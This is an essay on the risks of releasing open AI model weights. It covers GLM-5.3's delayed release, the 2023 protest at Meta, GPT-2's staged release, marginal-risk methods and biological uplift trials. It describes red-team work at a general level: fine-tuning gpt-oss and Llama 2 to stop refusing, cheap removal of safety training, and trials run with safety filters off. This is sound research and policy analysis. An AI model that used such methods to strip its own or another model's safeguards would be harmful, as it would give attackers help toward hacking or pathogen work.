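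The defenders' head start is more likely to last. Z.ai claimed that its GLM models had found more than 2,400 security flaws, over 1,000 of them critical or high in severity, including some in the Linux kernel. It also offered to scan open-source projects for bugs. Once maintainers have fixed a flaw and users have installed the fix, an attacker with GLM-5.3 can no longer exploit it. But two weeks is a short time to fix flaws and get the fixes installed. The 2,400 flaws are also a total for several models, so they don't measure what this delay achieved.

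Whether two weeks was long enough also depends on how dangerous the model was. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose company sells competing models, warned on 17 August that open models with hacking skills near the state of the art would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape", and linked to GLM-5.3's launch page. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* contrasts this warning with a joint test of Kimi K3 by the US and UK institutes in July. Kimi did not achieve the most severe outcome, running code of its choice on the target, in any of 41 ExploitBench tasks, while the best closed models did so in an average of 20 with their safeguards off. But on Z.ai's run of that benchmark, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% and Kimi 32.2%, so Kimi's result is limited reassurance about GLM-5.3.

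A more basic weakness of the plan was that Z.ai did not yet have the test results when it announced the delay, but said the weights would be public in two weeks. A delay has option value only if a bad result can stop the release. In the example above, a developer that waits and then publishes regardless of the results ends up with −6, which is worse than publishing at once. Z.ai gave up much less than half of its model's useful life, so the head start alone may have justified the wait. To get the option value as well, a developer has to decide before testing which results would make it keep the weights private.

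## Dangerous now or dangerous later: the 2023 protest at Meta

The argument against releasing model weights is strongest for models that don't exist yet, but people judge it by the models they have used. In 2023 those were chatbots that made up quotations and got sums wrong, so people could reasonably doubt that publishing one was dangerous. Campaigners can reply that today's models are already dangerous, which is easy to picture but in 2023 was not true of catastrophic harm. Or they can say that later models will be dangerous, which is better supported but requires people to act on a forecast. The organisers of a protest in San Francisco in September 2023 made both claims, and people who shared their worries were arguing about the wording before the protest took place.

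### Twenty-five people on Howard Street

*Mark Zuckerberg just made Meta’s A.I. models open source* (Confino, 2023) reported that Meta made its language model Llama 2 free for research and commercial use on 18 July 2023. Two months later, in *Protest against Meta's irreversible proliferation (Sept 29, San Francisco)*, Elmore (2023) invited readers of the Effective Altruism Forum to gather outside the company's office at 250 Howard Street. Her announcement began, "Meta’s frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe." She wrote that people could remove any safety measures because the weights were public. She called on Meta to stop "irreversible proliferation" before it released more advanced models, to take AI risks seriously and to accept responsibility for harms. She later dropped a complaint that Llama was not truly open source, because the complaint confused people.

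Elmore scheduled the protest for four o'clock on a Friday so that protesters could talk to employees on their way home. She had said in her forum thread that even 12 people would be a success if the organisers learned from it and the press came. In The Inside View's *Holly Elmore on AI Pause Advocacy*, she put the turnout at about 25, though her interviewer had remembered ten.

One banner read "Don't open source doomsday", according to DailyAI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, carried a sign that read only "Careful Now". In the dialogue that jacobjacob hosted, he explained that he wasn't sure what else he could fit on a sign and fully endorse. The banner is memorable, but nobody thought Llama 2 was doomsday, so passers-by had to work out that it was about some later model. Miles's sign was accurate, but so general that it could have been a warning about any hazard.

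The protest drew more press interest than Elmore expected, and she said she could hardly handle it. IEEE Spectrum, an engineering magazine, covered the protest in an article excerpted in beSpacific's *Protesters Decry Meta's "Irreversible Proliferation" of AI*. Her second protest, aimed at the British government's AI summit, got less attention. She thought a dispute outside a company's own building was easier to follow, and she suspected that many journalists already wanted to say things about Meta. The coverage therefore shows that a dispute with Meta was news, but it doesn't show that many readers learned what weights are. DailyAI explained the protesters' case fairly, then ended with the worry that leaving AI to a select few might be no better.

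Some of the reaction was hostile. Elmore called the open-source machine-learning crowd "pretty nasty". Some people disliked the activist tone, and others found the message too technical. One forum reader thought she had picked the wrong company because Meta was behind its rivals, which talked about safety while racing to build something far more powerful.

### What "unsafe" meant

The longest argument in the thread was about the announcement's first sentence. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, wrote that current models were nowhere near as dangerous as the ones most AI safety people worried about. Since "current models are not dangerous yet" was already a main objection to working on AI safety, he thought it especially important to be precise about this. He suggested that Elmore say clearly that she was protesting against Meta's policy of releasing weights, because of what future models might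 be able to do. His comment got a higher score than the announcement, though from readers who mostly shared his concerns.

Elmore replied that the models were already unsafe because of what people could use them for, and that releasing weights would become more unsafe later. Ngo answered that using one word in two such different senses was "effectively a motte and bailey", which means making a bold claim and retreating to a modest one when challenged. He feared that in five or ten years, people would take proposals to prevent a catastrophe less seriously because earlier claims about harm had turned out to be false.

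"Unsafe" can mean that anyone can remove a model's safeguards, or that the model could do great harm without them. Llama 2 was unsafe in the first sense, and removing its safeguards was hardly necessary because Meta had also published a base version with no safety training, according to the press release in insideHPC's *Protestors to Meta AI* (2023). It was probably safe in the second sense, as even MIRI accepted.

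So Elmore was right that both statements were defensible if "unsafe now" meant ordinary misuse. Some of that misuse was real. Peter Park, an AI safety researcher at MIT, said in the press release that people were already using openly released models to make non-consensual pornography and hateful content. Meta called the alleged Chinese military use of its models unauthorised, but Transformer's *Meta's AI 'safeguards' are an elaborate fiction* dismissed that description as meaningless. But listeners can't tell which meaning of "fundamentally unsafe" a speaker intends, and the more alarming one was false.

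Mixing the two also lets opponents choose which claim to attack. The press release covered hateful output, phishing, dangerous chemicals, biological attacks, autonomous agents and propaganda. Miles pointed out in the dialogue that if you say three things, people who disagree can respond to the weakest and appear to win. Another commenter on the forum, orthonormal, worried that if the campaign succeeded, a government might pass rules against the moderate harms of today's models that did nothing about the catastrophic ones.

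The organisers adjusted their wording. The press release's headline, "Sharing model weights is fundamentally unsafe", was about the policy, as Ngo had asked. Elmore told reporters that releasing weights was a dangerous policy and would become more dangerous as the models grew more powerful, which is close to Ngo's version and easy to understand. But a week later, DailyAI's description of the protest also quoted the original sentence from the forum.

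### Does the public notice?

Tyler Johnston, who had worked in animal advocacy, thought Ngo was asking for precision that would be wasted on a protest. He guessed that most people don't notice the difference between "this company's models are unsafe" and "this company's policy on models is unsafe". They hear that the company's AI work is bad, and that is enough to put pressure on the company. Precision matters later, when people draft laws or negotiate with the company. He had seen animal campaigns win quite detailed policies with much vaguer protests. He also thought that leaving out present harms could bring a backlash from people who see talk of extinction as a distraction.

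He is probably right about someone glancing at a banner from a passing car, but other people read the same words. Animal campaigners can shout a slogan in the street and send a lawyer to the meeting with the details, whereas Elmore's few paragraphs had to serve Meta's engineers, journalists and policy people. Supporters notice mistakes too. After a later protest, outside OpenAI, Elmore wrote that she had made an error in the press release. Before the night was over, an attendee had sent her a document that, by her account, accused her of deceptive practices.

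A commenter called simeon_c went further than Johnston and doubted that any social movement had ever been well calibrated. He guessed that alarmism had helped climate campaigners succeed. Greg Colbourn added that climate protesters had not made climate scientists look like alarmists. Neither offered evidence beyond his own impression. The comparison is also imperfect, because climate scientists and climate protesters are mostly different people, and the scientists had decades of measurements behind them. In 2023 so few people campaigned about AI risk that, as Miles complained, a single group had to cover a wide range of opinion. One campaigner's mistake was therefore more likely to count against the others.

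Ngo's worry about baggage is also a guess, but simple arithmetic shows how it would work. Suppose a careful speaker's warnings come true half the time and an alarmist's one time in twenty, and a listener thinks a speaker is equally likely to be either.

| Warnings so far with no harm | Chance that the speaker is careful | Chance that the next warning comes true |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 28% |
| 1 | 34% | 21% |
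| 3 | 13% | 11% |

I made these numbers up, and real listeners don't calculate like this. Some warnings also fail to come true because somebody heeded them, and the speaker gets little credit for that. Still, three alarms about harmless models would cut the listener's belief in the fourth by more than half, and the fourth might be about a model that can help design a pathogen. A speaker who says "this model is fine, but a later one may not be" loses no credibility when the first model turns out to be fine.

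### GPT-2, seven years on

An earlier warning about weights came on 14 February 2019, when OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion weights, but published only a much smaller version. OpenAI explained in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) that it was concerned about misuse, such as misleading news articles, impersonation, spam and phishing.

The company then published larger versions one at a time, a staged release that Solaiman (2019) described in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*.

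| 2019 | Largest public version | What OpenAI reported at that stage |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million weights | Concern about deceptive, biased or abusive text at scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a model of similar ability |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had replicated GPT-2; 72% of one group of readers found its articles credible, against 83% for real New York Times articles |
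| November | 1.5 billion | "No strong evidence of misuse so far"; readers rated the text 6.91 out of 10 for credibility, against 6.72 for the August version |

OpenAI handled the release carefully. In August it wrote that malicious use of the 774-million-parameter version, or a partner's findings, could still change its plan to publish the largest one. This left room for a bad result to stop the release, unlike Z.ai's fixed two-week delay in 2026. Researchers at the Middlebury Institute showed that extremists could fine-tune GPT-2 to write propaganda. OpenAI still released the full model in November, partly because it was only slightly more convincing than the version already public, and admitted that it could not be aware of every threat.

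Reactions at the time were mixed. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, told MIT Technology Review that he applauded the gradual release but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Chip Huyen, then an engineer at Nvidia, thought the gradual release had done little good because others could easily replicate the work, but that it might set a useful precedent.

OpenAI called the decision an experiment, wrote that it was not sure it was right, and expected its concerns to grow as models improved. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019) argued for release the next day, and noted that even OpenAI didn't claim to be confident. People have since forgotten most of these caveats. They remember GPT-2 as the model that OpenAI called "too dangerous to release", a phrase that doesn't appear in the announcement.

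The GPT-2 episode came up again in April 2026, when Anthropic declined to offer its model Claude Mythos Preview to the public. The model was closed, so Anthropic was deciding who could use it, not whether to publish its weights. Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model* reported that this was the first time since GPT-2 that a major developer had called a system too dangerous for the public. Two months later Anthropic began selling a version with more safeguards. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, Marcus told readers they had seen it all before: "Scare, hype, release." He pointed out that Dario Amodei, Daniela Amodei and Jack Clark had signed the GPT-2 announcement and were now at Anthropic.

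I think Marcus is wrong about Mythos. Anthropic had said in April that it meant to develop safeguards first and offer such models widely afterwards, so the later release was not a climbdown. There was also much more evidence of danger than in 2019. The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* reports that the model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. It also produced 181 working exploits for a set of flaws in the Firefox browser, where its predecessor had produced two in several hundred attempts. Outside Anthropic, Greg Kroah-Hartman, a leading Linux developer, said that AI-written security reports had gone within about a month from junk to something he had to take seriously.

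But his post does show that an earlier alarm can make later warnings easier to dismiss. When a staged release goes well, the model ends up public and no disaster follows, which from outside looks the same as a false alarm. Seven years later, a critic could still cite GPT-2 to dismiss a warning backed by far better evidence. The damage was limited because other people looked at the evidence. Willison, quoted by The Decoder, said that calling a model too dangerous to release was a great way to build buzz, but that he expected the caution was warranted this time.

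### Adding a condition

A campaigner can avoid the ambiguity by tying the demand to a capability threshold, a stated level of dangerous ability at which different release rules apply. For example, they could say, "Developers should not publish the weights of a model that could guide a beginner through making a pandemic virus." This claim is about future models, but people can check whether present models meet the threshold. It would have been as true in 2023 as it is now, and harmless Llama releases would not have counted against it.

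| Wording | What a harmless release does to it |
|---|---|
| "Meta's frontier AI models are fundamentally unsafe" | Makes it look false |
| "Sharing model weights is fundamentally unsafe" | Makes it look exaggerated |
| Releasing weights gets more dangerous as models get more powerful | Nothing, but the statement doesn't say when to stop |
| Don't publish a model that could guide a beginner to a pandemic virus | Nothing, unless the model had that ability |

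The protest provides a little evidence that such a claim can persuade people. Matthew Barnett told the forum that he was vaguely against trying to stop AI development and didn't think the Llama models were dangerous. He planned to come anyway, because he expected that if Meta kept publishing its models, terrorists would eventually be able to use them. The phrase "fundamentally unsafe" would not have persuaded him, though he was only one person and unusually well informed.

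The obvious drawback is length. The sentence about the pandemic virus has 19 words, while the disputed one had seven. Participants in the Elmore and Miles dialogue brought up an old post called *You Get About Five Words* and the joke about protesters with giant signs full of tiny print. But "Don't publish AI that could help start a pandemic" keeps the condition in only nine words. It leaves out weights, so someone may think it applies to closed models, but a leaflet can clear that up.

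It is harder to say who decides that a model has reached the threshold, and Elmore doubts that anyone can. Speaking about when to pause AI development, she argued that you can't plan to stop just before the point of danger if you don't know where it is. The same objection applies to releasing weights. She added that government is slow, so campaigners have to start asking long before they need its answer.

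Her second point actually supports a conditional demand, since people can ask today for a rule that takes effect later. Her first point is a real problem, because no test can rule out hidden abilities. A regulator can partly allow for that by setting the threshold well below the ability it fears. For example, it might act when a model gives expert-level help with several difficult steps of the work, rather than waiting until it can guide a beginner through all of them. That would sometimes block a harmless model, and the campaigners would then have to defend a restriction with no visible benefit.

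Leaving the decision to the developer isn't satisfactory either. Meta now cites "novel safety concerns" as a reason to withhold its most capable models, according to AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, which argues against such caution. Withholding them seems to be what the protesters wanted, but outsiders can't tell whether the decision is about safety or business unless Meta says which ability worries it and how it measured that ability. A stated threshold makes it harder for a company to ignore a danger or use one as an excuse.

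A conditional demand is also easy to agree to without changing anything. In September 2023 Meta could have promised never to publish a model that helps people make pandemic viruses and then carried on as before, because Llama 2 was not such a model. Meeting the demand to "stop releasing weights" would at least have required an immediate change. The protesters could have made a conditional demand that also required one by asking Meta to name, before its next release, the test results that would make it keep the weights private, and to let outsiders run the tests. Meta could have done this without anyone first having to agree that Llama 2 was dangerous.

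## Compared with what? Marginal risk and the effect of many releases

Knowing that a model has crossed a capability threshold doesn't settle whether it should be released. Suppose a model could guide a beginner through several steps of making a virus. An expert will ask whether the beginner could have got the same guidance from a search engine, a closed chatbot or an open model that is already on thousands of hard drives. A release's marginal risk is the risk it adds to what these sources already pose. Marginal risk is worth assessing, but judging releases this way can make each one in a long series seem minor.

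### A method with six steps

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out how to assess the marginal risk of open models. Most of the 25 authors were academics or worked for non-profits, but a few worked for Meta, Hugging Face and GitHub, which publish or host open models. They ask an analyst to:

1. name the threat, including who would carry it out and with what resources;
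2. describe the risk that exists without open models;
3. describe the defences that already exist;
4. look for evidence that open models add to the risk;
5. work out how easily defenders could respond;
6. state the assumptions and uncertainties.

Without step 2, almost any capable model looks frightening. A language model may give accurate information about a dangerous pathogen, but Wikipedia may too. Kapoor and colleagues checked seven studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found the analysis incomplete in six. They added that the studies could still be right, but did not show on their own that open models had increased the risk.

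The method doesn't always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk low for software that finds security flaws automatically, because attackers had used such tools for years, there was no evidence of criminals succeeding with open models, and defenders could use the same models. They judged the risk considerable for fake sexual images of real people. People had long made these with Photoshop, and users of one Telegram bot had generated more than 100,000, but open image models made it much easier for unskilled people to make pictures of a specific person on a laptop, and this had already harmed people.

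Their conclusion about security flaws assumed that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. An estimate of marginal risk is valid only for the date it was made, and GLM-5.3's exploit scores are a good reason to repeat the analysis.

### Why experts insist on the comparison

Part of the reason is practical. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) explains that absolute risk is hard to quantify because catastrophes are rare and there is little evidence about them. Comparing two models is easier. European transport regulation similarly requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art.

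*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends marginal risk as the usual measure when AI worsens a risk that people already face, such as cyberattacks. Marginal risk is less useful for a new risk, such as an AI system that escapes human control, because there is little to compare it with.

A campaigner who says "this release is dangerous" has to show that the model gives harmful help, that attackers could not have got similar help elsewhere, and that defenders will not adapt.

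The result also depends on the baseline, or what the new model is compared with. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a beginner's chance of completing some dangerous task is 1% with a search engine, 2% with a well-guarded closed model, 4% with the best open model already available and 5% with the new one. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the search engine, three compared with the closed model and one compared with the existing open model. One person can say that it makes success five times as likely and another that it adds one percentage point, even if they agree about what it can do.

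*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) says that developers have not settled on a baseline. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* reports that most evaluations still don't systematically compare models with existing tools and closed models. So when an expert asks a campaigner for evidence of marginal risk, often nobody has measured it, including the company that built the model.

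### NTIA's answer in 2024

On 30 July, five months after asking for comments on open weights, NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open models but not restrict the models available at the time.

In *Public Safety*, the part of its report that covers weapons and hacking, NTIA wrote that no model at the time, open or closed, gave people more help designing biological, chemical or nuclear weapons than they could find on the internet. It was unclear how open models compared with closed ones and search engines as sources of such information. The marginal risk from hacking was also uncertain, and probably depended on the type of attack and the attacker's skill.

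NTIA also accepted much of the case against release. It agreed that nobody could feasibly reverse a release and cited research in which removing the safety training from a Llama 2 model cost less than $200.

NTIA used "unclear" to mean hard to measure, not low. In a passage quoted in Nextgov's *NTIA advocates open AI model weights in report to White House* (2024), it called quantifying the marginal risks and benefits "extremely difficult", even for someone who could predict perfectly how well future models would perform. It therefore advised the government to collect evidence, evaluate it and act on it. NTIA also wanted to keep the option of restricting some kinds of weights later.

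That was reasonable advice about the models of 2024, but NTIA itself warned that evidence for a restriction might emerge only after models with the dangerous abilities had been released. If those models were open, the government could then restrict only later ones.

Officials could partly avoid this problem by watching closed models, which usually reach a given ability some months before open ones. They would then have to agree on a restriction within those months.

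### What OpenAI tested before releasing gpt-oss

In August 2025 OpenAI published gpt-oss, its first open language model since GPT-2. Developers of open models had mostly reported how often the released version refused harmful requests, but that rate matters little if users can remove the refusals. OpenAI wanted to know what a determined attacker could do with the weights.

In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) played that attacker. They assumed the attacker was a skilled team with millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but without the means to train a similar model from scratch. First they rewarded the larger version of gpt-oss for answering harmful requests, until it refused almost none. Then they trained it to do better at biology by giving it specialised questions and a web browser. Some questions contained laboratory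 protocols into which another AI model had inserted errors. They trained a separate version on 264 hacking puzzles.

They compared the results with o3, a closed OpenAI model, and with three open models: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Alibaba's Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 below its "High" risk level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives beginners meaningful help in creating a known biological threat.

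| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss against o3 | Against open models |
|---|---|---|
| Practical know-how in biology | 1 point higher | About the same as Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in laboratory protocols | Lower | Slightly higher than DeepSeek |
| Written questions on creating a biological threat | Lower | No clear difference from any of the three |
| Working out why an experiment failed | Lower | Clearly higher than all three |
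| Four outside biology tests, on average | About the same | 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek with a browser |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Lower | Not compared |

Wallace and colleagues concluded that releasing gpt-oss might add a small amount of new biological capability but would not significantly advance the frontier. This conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release the model.

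The study is much more informative than a refusal rate, and it states its limits openly. The rival models were not fine-tuned, so the study probably underestimated them and overstated what gpt-oss added. On the other hand, an attacker with better data or tools might have got more out of gpt-oss. The hacking results don't show how gpt-oss compared with other open models. That probably mattered little in 2025, since neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any of the simulated network attacks without hints.

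How risky gpt-oss looks on the written questions depends heavily on the baseline. OpenAI put the score of human experts at roughly 20%. The released version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer, and the fine-tuned version beat the experts. But the three open models that people could already download scored about the same as the fine-tuned version, so its score indicated very little marginal risk.

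Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel object in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* that OpenAI judged its model against a "moving target" and without external oversight. The second objection is slightly harsh, because SecureBio, a non-profit, helped run the four outside biology tests and other groups commented on the work, although OpenAI made the decision.

The first complaint is harder to answer. OpenAI could call the added risk of gpt-oss small partly because DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba had already published capable models. The next developer could then point to gpt-oss to make the same argument. According to Özcan and colleagues, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar ability within weeks, without presenting comparable evaluations.

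### Ten small increases

In reply to the argument from marginal risk, Bengio and colleagues say that small increases in risk can compound over successive releases, even if each increase looks acceptable. Suppose each of ten releases makes an attack 10% more likely than it was before that release. After the tenth, the attack is about 2.6 times (1.1¹⁰) as likely as it was at the start.

| Release | Increase over the previous level | Increase since the start |
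|---|---|---|
| 1st | 10% | 10% |
| 3rd | 10% | 33% |
| 5th | 10% | 61% |
| 10th | 10% | 159% |

Each of the ten developers can truthfully say that its model made little difference. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) warns that using existing models as the baseline could lead to exponential growth in risk, and calls it a "slippery slope" to judge an open model only against the previous open release. Wallace and colleagues advise developers to consider absolute risk as well as marginal risk, in case a series of releases adds up to a dangerous level of risk without any single release standing out.

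A limit on the marginal risk of each release would be easy to get around. A LessWrong post called *marginal risk is bs* points out that developers can reduce the marginal risk of each release by taking smaller steps at the same overall pace. For example, a rule against adding more than 5% to the risk would block a release that added 10%, but would allow two that added 4.9% each, for almost the same total.

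A fixed baseline avoids this problem. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* recommends that developers state whether they are comparing a model with a world without modern AI, such as the technology of 2023, or with the most dangerous models already available. If a government measured from a fixed date and refused to let the risk double, it would block the eighth release in the example. This is a little unfair to the eighth developer, whose model would add the same percentage as the first. The block would also come late, because the first seven releases would already have raised the risk to 1.95 times its starting level.

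The 10% is only an illustration, and whether 2.6 times is a lot depends on the starting risk. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

Defences may also improve between releases. If defenders remove 5% of the risk after each release, ten releases multiply the total by about 1.55 instead of 2.6. If they remove just over 9%, the total doesn't grow. Some releases may also add no risk because they only duplicate what people already have. This arithmetic shows why someone should measure the total risk, but it doesn't establish whether that total is rising.

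### "Someone else will do it"

The invented release example from earlier can include a rival. In that example, publishing at once was worth 4 on average, and waiting to learn whether the model was dangerous was worth 9. Let *q* be the probability that a rival publishes an equivalent model at once anyway. If the rival does, people get the same benefits and face the same danger as if the first developer had published, so waiting is worth only 4. On average,

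value of waiting = (1 − *q*) × 9 + *q* × 4 = 9 − 5*q*.

The advantage of waiting over publishing is therefore 5 − 5*q*. It is 5 if no rival will publish, 2.5 if the chance that one will is 50%, 0.5 if the chance is 90%, and zero if a rival is certain to publish. The reply "someone else will do it" is right to that extent, and it gets stronger as the number of possible publishers grows. With five rivals, each with an independent 30% chance of publishing, *q* is about 83% and the advantage of waiting falls to roughly 0.8.

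But the advantage of waiting never falls below zero, so a rival can remove the developer's reason to wait without giving it a reason to publish. That reason has to come from something else, such as lost business. If waiting also costs 1 in lost business, publishing is the better choice once *q* is above 80%.

**The calculation assumes that the rival publishes immediately.** In the example, the danger appears only in period two. If the rival publishes an untested equivalent at the start of that period, users have gone without the model in period one and still face the danger. Waiting is then worth −6, and publishing at once is better if *q* is more than one-third, so the case for waiting is weaker than the simple formula suggests.

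Waiting could still make sense if defenders used the delay to prepare. If the rival is certain to publish, though, their preparation would have to prevent two-thirds of the expected loss to make waiting as good as publishing. Waiting could also make sense if the developer shared its test results and the rival then decided to keep its own weights private.

**A rival's model may not be a perfect substitute.** Williams and colleagues examine a related excuse, that a company can weaken its safeguards because a competitor's are already weaker. The risk of misuse stays the same only if attackers know about the competitor's model, can easily switch to it and gain nothing from using both together. Williams and colleagues doubt that the first two conditions hold and think the third is unlikely to. A second open model could therefore help attackers even if it scores no better than the first.

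The argument that someone else will release a similar model anyway is also stronger for deliberate misuse than for accidents. *marginal risk is bs* describes two equally careless laboratories, each with a 1% chance of starting a pandemic every month. The existence of one doesn't make the other acceptable, because together they have a monthly chance of nearly 2%. Accidents with AI models can add up in the same way, since more people are exposed to bad medical advice when more models give it. Deliberate misuse is different, because an attacker who already has one good hacking model gains less from another.

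Judging each model only by the risk it adds can leave no developer responsible for a catastrophe. In its February 2025 safety framework, Meta counted a model as a critical risk only if a catastrophe would not occur "without this particular model". Taken literally, if two companies publish equivalent models and either would be enough for an attack, neither model counts as a critical risk, because the attack could happen without it.

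Williams and colleagues compare this kind of reasoning to a defense that asbestos mine operators could offer when a worker gets cancer. The worker has been employed at five mines, and exposure at any two is enough to cause the disease. Each operator could say that its own precautions would not have saved the worker, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold all five liable.

**The largest omission is that *q* is not fixed.** It depends partly on what developers expect of one another. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* warns that if companies take their competitors' future models into account, each may behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to. In the example, if two developers are each sure the other will publish, neither has anything to gain by waiting. The result is worth 4 if both publish, compared with 9 if both wait.

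This is a practical concern because Williams and colleagues found that, as of October 2025, at least six large AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had safety policies that referred to competitors' models in this way. OpenAI's policy tries to limit the damage by requiring the company, if it weakens its safeguards because of a competitor, to say so publicly and remain more protective than that competitor. OpenAI can't promise to remain more protective when it comes to weights it has published.

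One developer's restraint can also make rivals less likely to release. If its public refusal to publish lowers *q*, the chance of a rival release, from 90% to 70%, the advantage of waiting triples from 0.5 to 1.5. Campaigners can try to lower *q* further by demanding the same promise from several companies at once, with each promise conditional on the others.

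## Evidence for a disaster that has not happened

Companies are unlikely to promise restraint unless someone can show them that a dangerous model is coming. There is no known case of anyone starting a pandemic with the help of an open model, so campaigners have to argue from what models will answer, how much the answers help volunteers in experiments, and what attackers do with the models they already have. People often present evidence about one of these questions as if it settled another.

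### Seventeen people and two chatbots

In October 2023, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues described a small experiment in *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access to pandemic agents?* They recruited 17 people in the Boston area, from complete non-experts to biology graduate students, and asked them to play terrorists who wanted to obtain a historical pandemic virus. For one to three hours, the participants could search the web and typed openly malicious questions into two versions of Meta's Llama 2. One version was the chatbot as Meta had released it, and the other was a copy fine-tuned not to refuse.

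Meta's version almost always refused, and the modified one nearly always tried to answer. No participant got enough information to obtain the virus, although one came very close. When the researchers asked the modified model about what participants had missed, it could supply the missing information each time. They concluded that publishing the weights of more capable future models would spread the ability to acquire pandemic agents, "no matter how robustly safeguarded" the models were. They wanted developers who release weights to carry insurance against catastrophic damage. They did not ask for a ban, though critics thought the insurance proposal would amount to one in practice.

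The design was a sensible test of safeguards. A future model with perfect safeguards would refuse every openly malicious request, and Llama 2 came close enough to doing so that it could stand in for such a model, as long as people made only openly malicious requests. The modified copy confirmed that such refusals are easy to remove.

But the experiment could not show whether the model had helped, because no comparison group used a search engine alone. All but one of the participants found the modified version much more helpful than Meta's, but Meta's had mostly refused to answer.

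A blogger who writes as 1a3orn made this criticism at length soon afterwards. 1a3orn argues that anyone who wants to restrict open models because of biological weapons has to show that the models provide information people can't easily find elsewhere, and that a lack of information is a large part of what stops people from making these weapons. If the main obstacle is getting materials or learning to work in a laboratory, even a model that teaches perfectly removes little of the difficulty.

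1a3orn had also traced the citations about biological weapons in a policy paper on open models from the Centre for the Governance of AI. A surprising number led back to one earlier classroom exercise, in which students questioned chatbots. Some of the same researchers had run it, and it had no control group either. Other citations led to speculation, or to statements by Anthropic based on data that outsiders could not see. A footnote in the policy paper said that existing models were not necessarily too risky to release, but an official who saw the references could easily have thought the evidence was much better than it was.

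One of the researchers behind the 2023 experiment conceded that a comparison group using a search engine would have made the study much more rigorous, and said the team had considered one but decided against it. The researcher also conceded that the results did not show that current open models significantly increased the risk, but argued that the main claim, which was about future models, still held because a capable model works like a cheap expert on call. 1a3orn thought that if the claim depends on what future models will do, an experiment with Llama 2 adds nothing to it. The researcher partly agreed, saying the team could perhaps have made the same case without the experiment, but policymakers might have found it less clear.

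The experiment illustrated a forecast, but it was easy to mistake for a measurement. The criticism removes the experimental support for the forecast but doesn't refute it. Testing the forecast required giving better models to some people and withholding them from others.

### Trials with a control group

In an uplift trial, one group gets AI and the internet, another gets only the internet, and researchers compare how well they do. In an early trial, the research organisation RAND had 15 teams plan biological attacks, some of them with chatbots from the summer of 2023, and found no significant difference in how workable the two groups' plans were. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), who describe RAND's trial in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, ran a much larger planning trial at Amazon, covering chemical, biological, radiological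 and nuclear (CBRN) attacks.

Two other trials tested biological skills more directly. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested novices in a laboratory, and *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) gave novices problems to solve on a computer.

| Trial | Participants | Task | Result with AI, compared with internet only |
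|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | 153 novices | Eight weeks of laboratory work | 5.2% completed the core tasks, against 6.6% |
| Zhang and colleagues | 57 novices | Biology problems on a computer | About 4.2 times as accurate |
| Gupta and colleagues | 527 non-experts | Written attack plans | Material uplift for radiological attacks only |

In early 2025 an OpenAI model outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, but it was unclear whether a novice could turn such answers into practical work (METR, 2026). To find out, the non-profit Active Site ran a laboratory trial with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience. They worked alone, for up to 39 four-hour sessions, on tasks that together model how scientists build a virus. Half could use the leading closed models of mid-2025, with the safety filters switched off.

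Only nine people completed the core tasks, four with AI and five without. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a real effect. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, a trial of this size would detect a doubling of the odds of success only about 36% of the time.

Other results were slightly more favourable to AI. The AI group did better on four of the five individual tasks and on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. Combining the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. AI may have helped quite a lot or slightly reduced the chance of success, but a fivefold improvement is very unlikely.

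The same trial can therefore produce two opposite headlines. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* reported that the models "didn't significantly help". Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* described a positive trend that was not statistically significant. Both are accurate, but the trial proved neither that AI is useless to novices nor that it produces a 40% improvement.

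The trial also gives some support to 1a3orn's point about obstacles. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because a video can show how to do something by hand. In one of the harder tasks, the models often recommended the wrong materials, and a novice may not know enough to notice.

The computer trial left out the manual work, and the effect was much larger. Participants with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without, with a plausible range from 2.63 to 6.87. They also outscored experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert results, although the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The models alone often did better still, so participants were not using the models' full capability.

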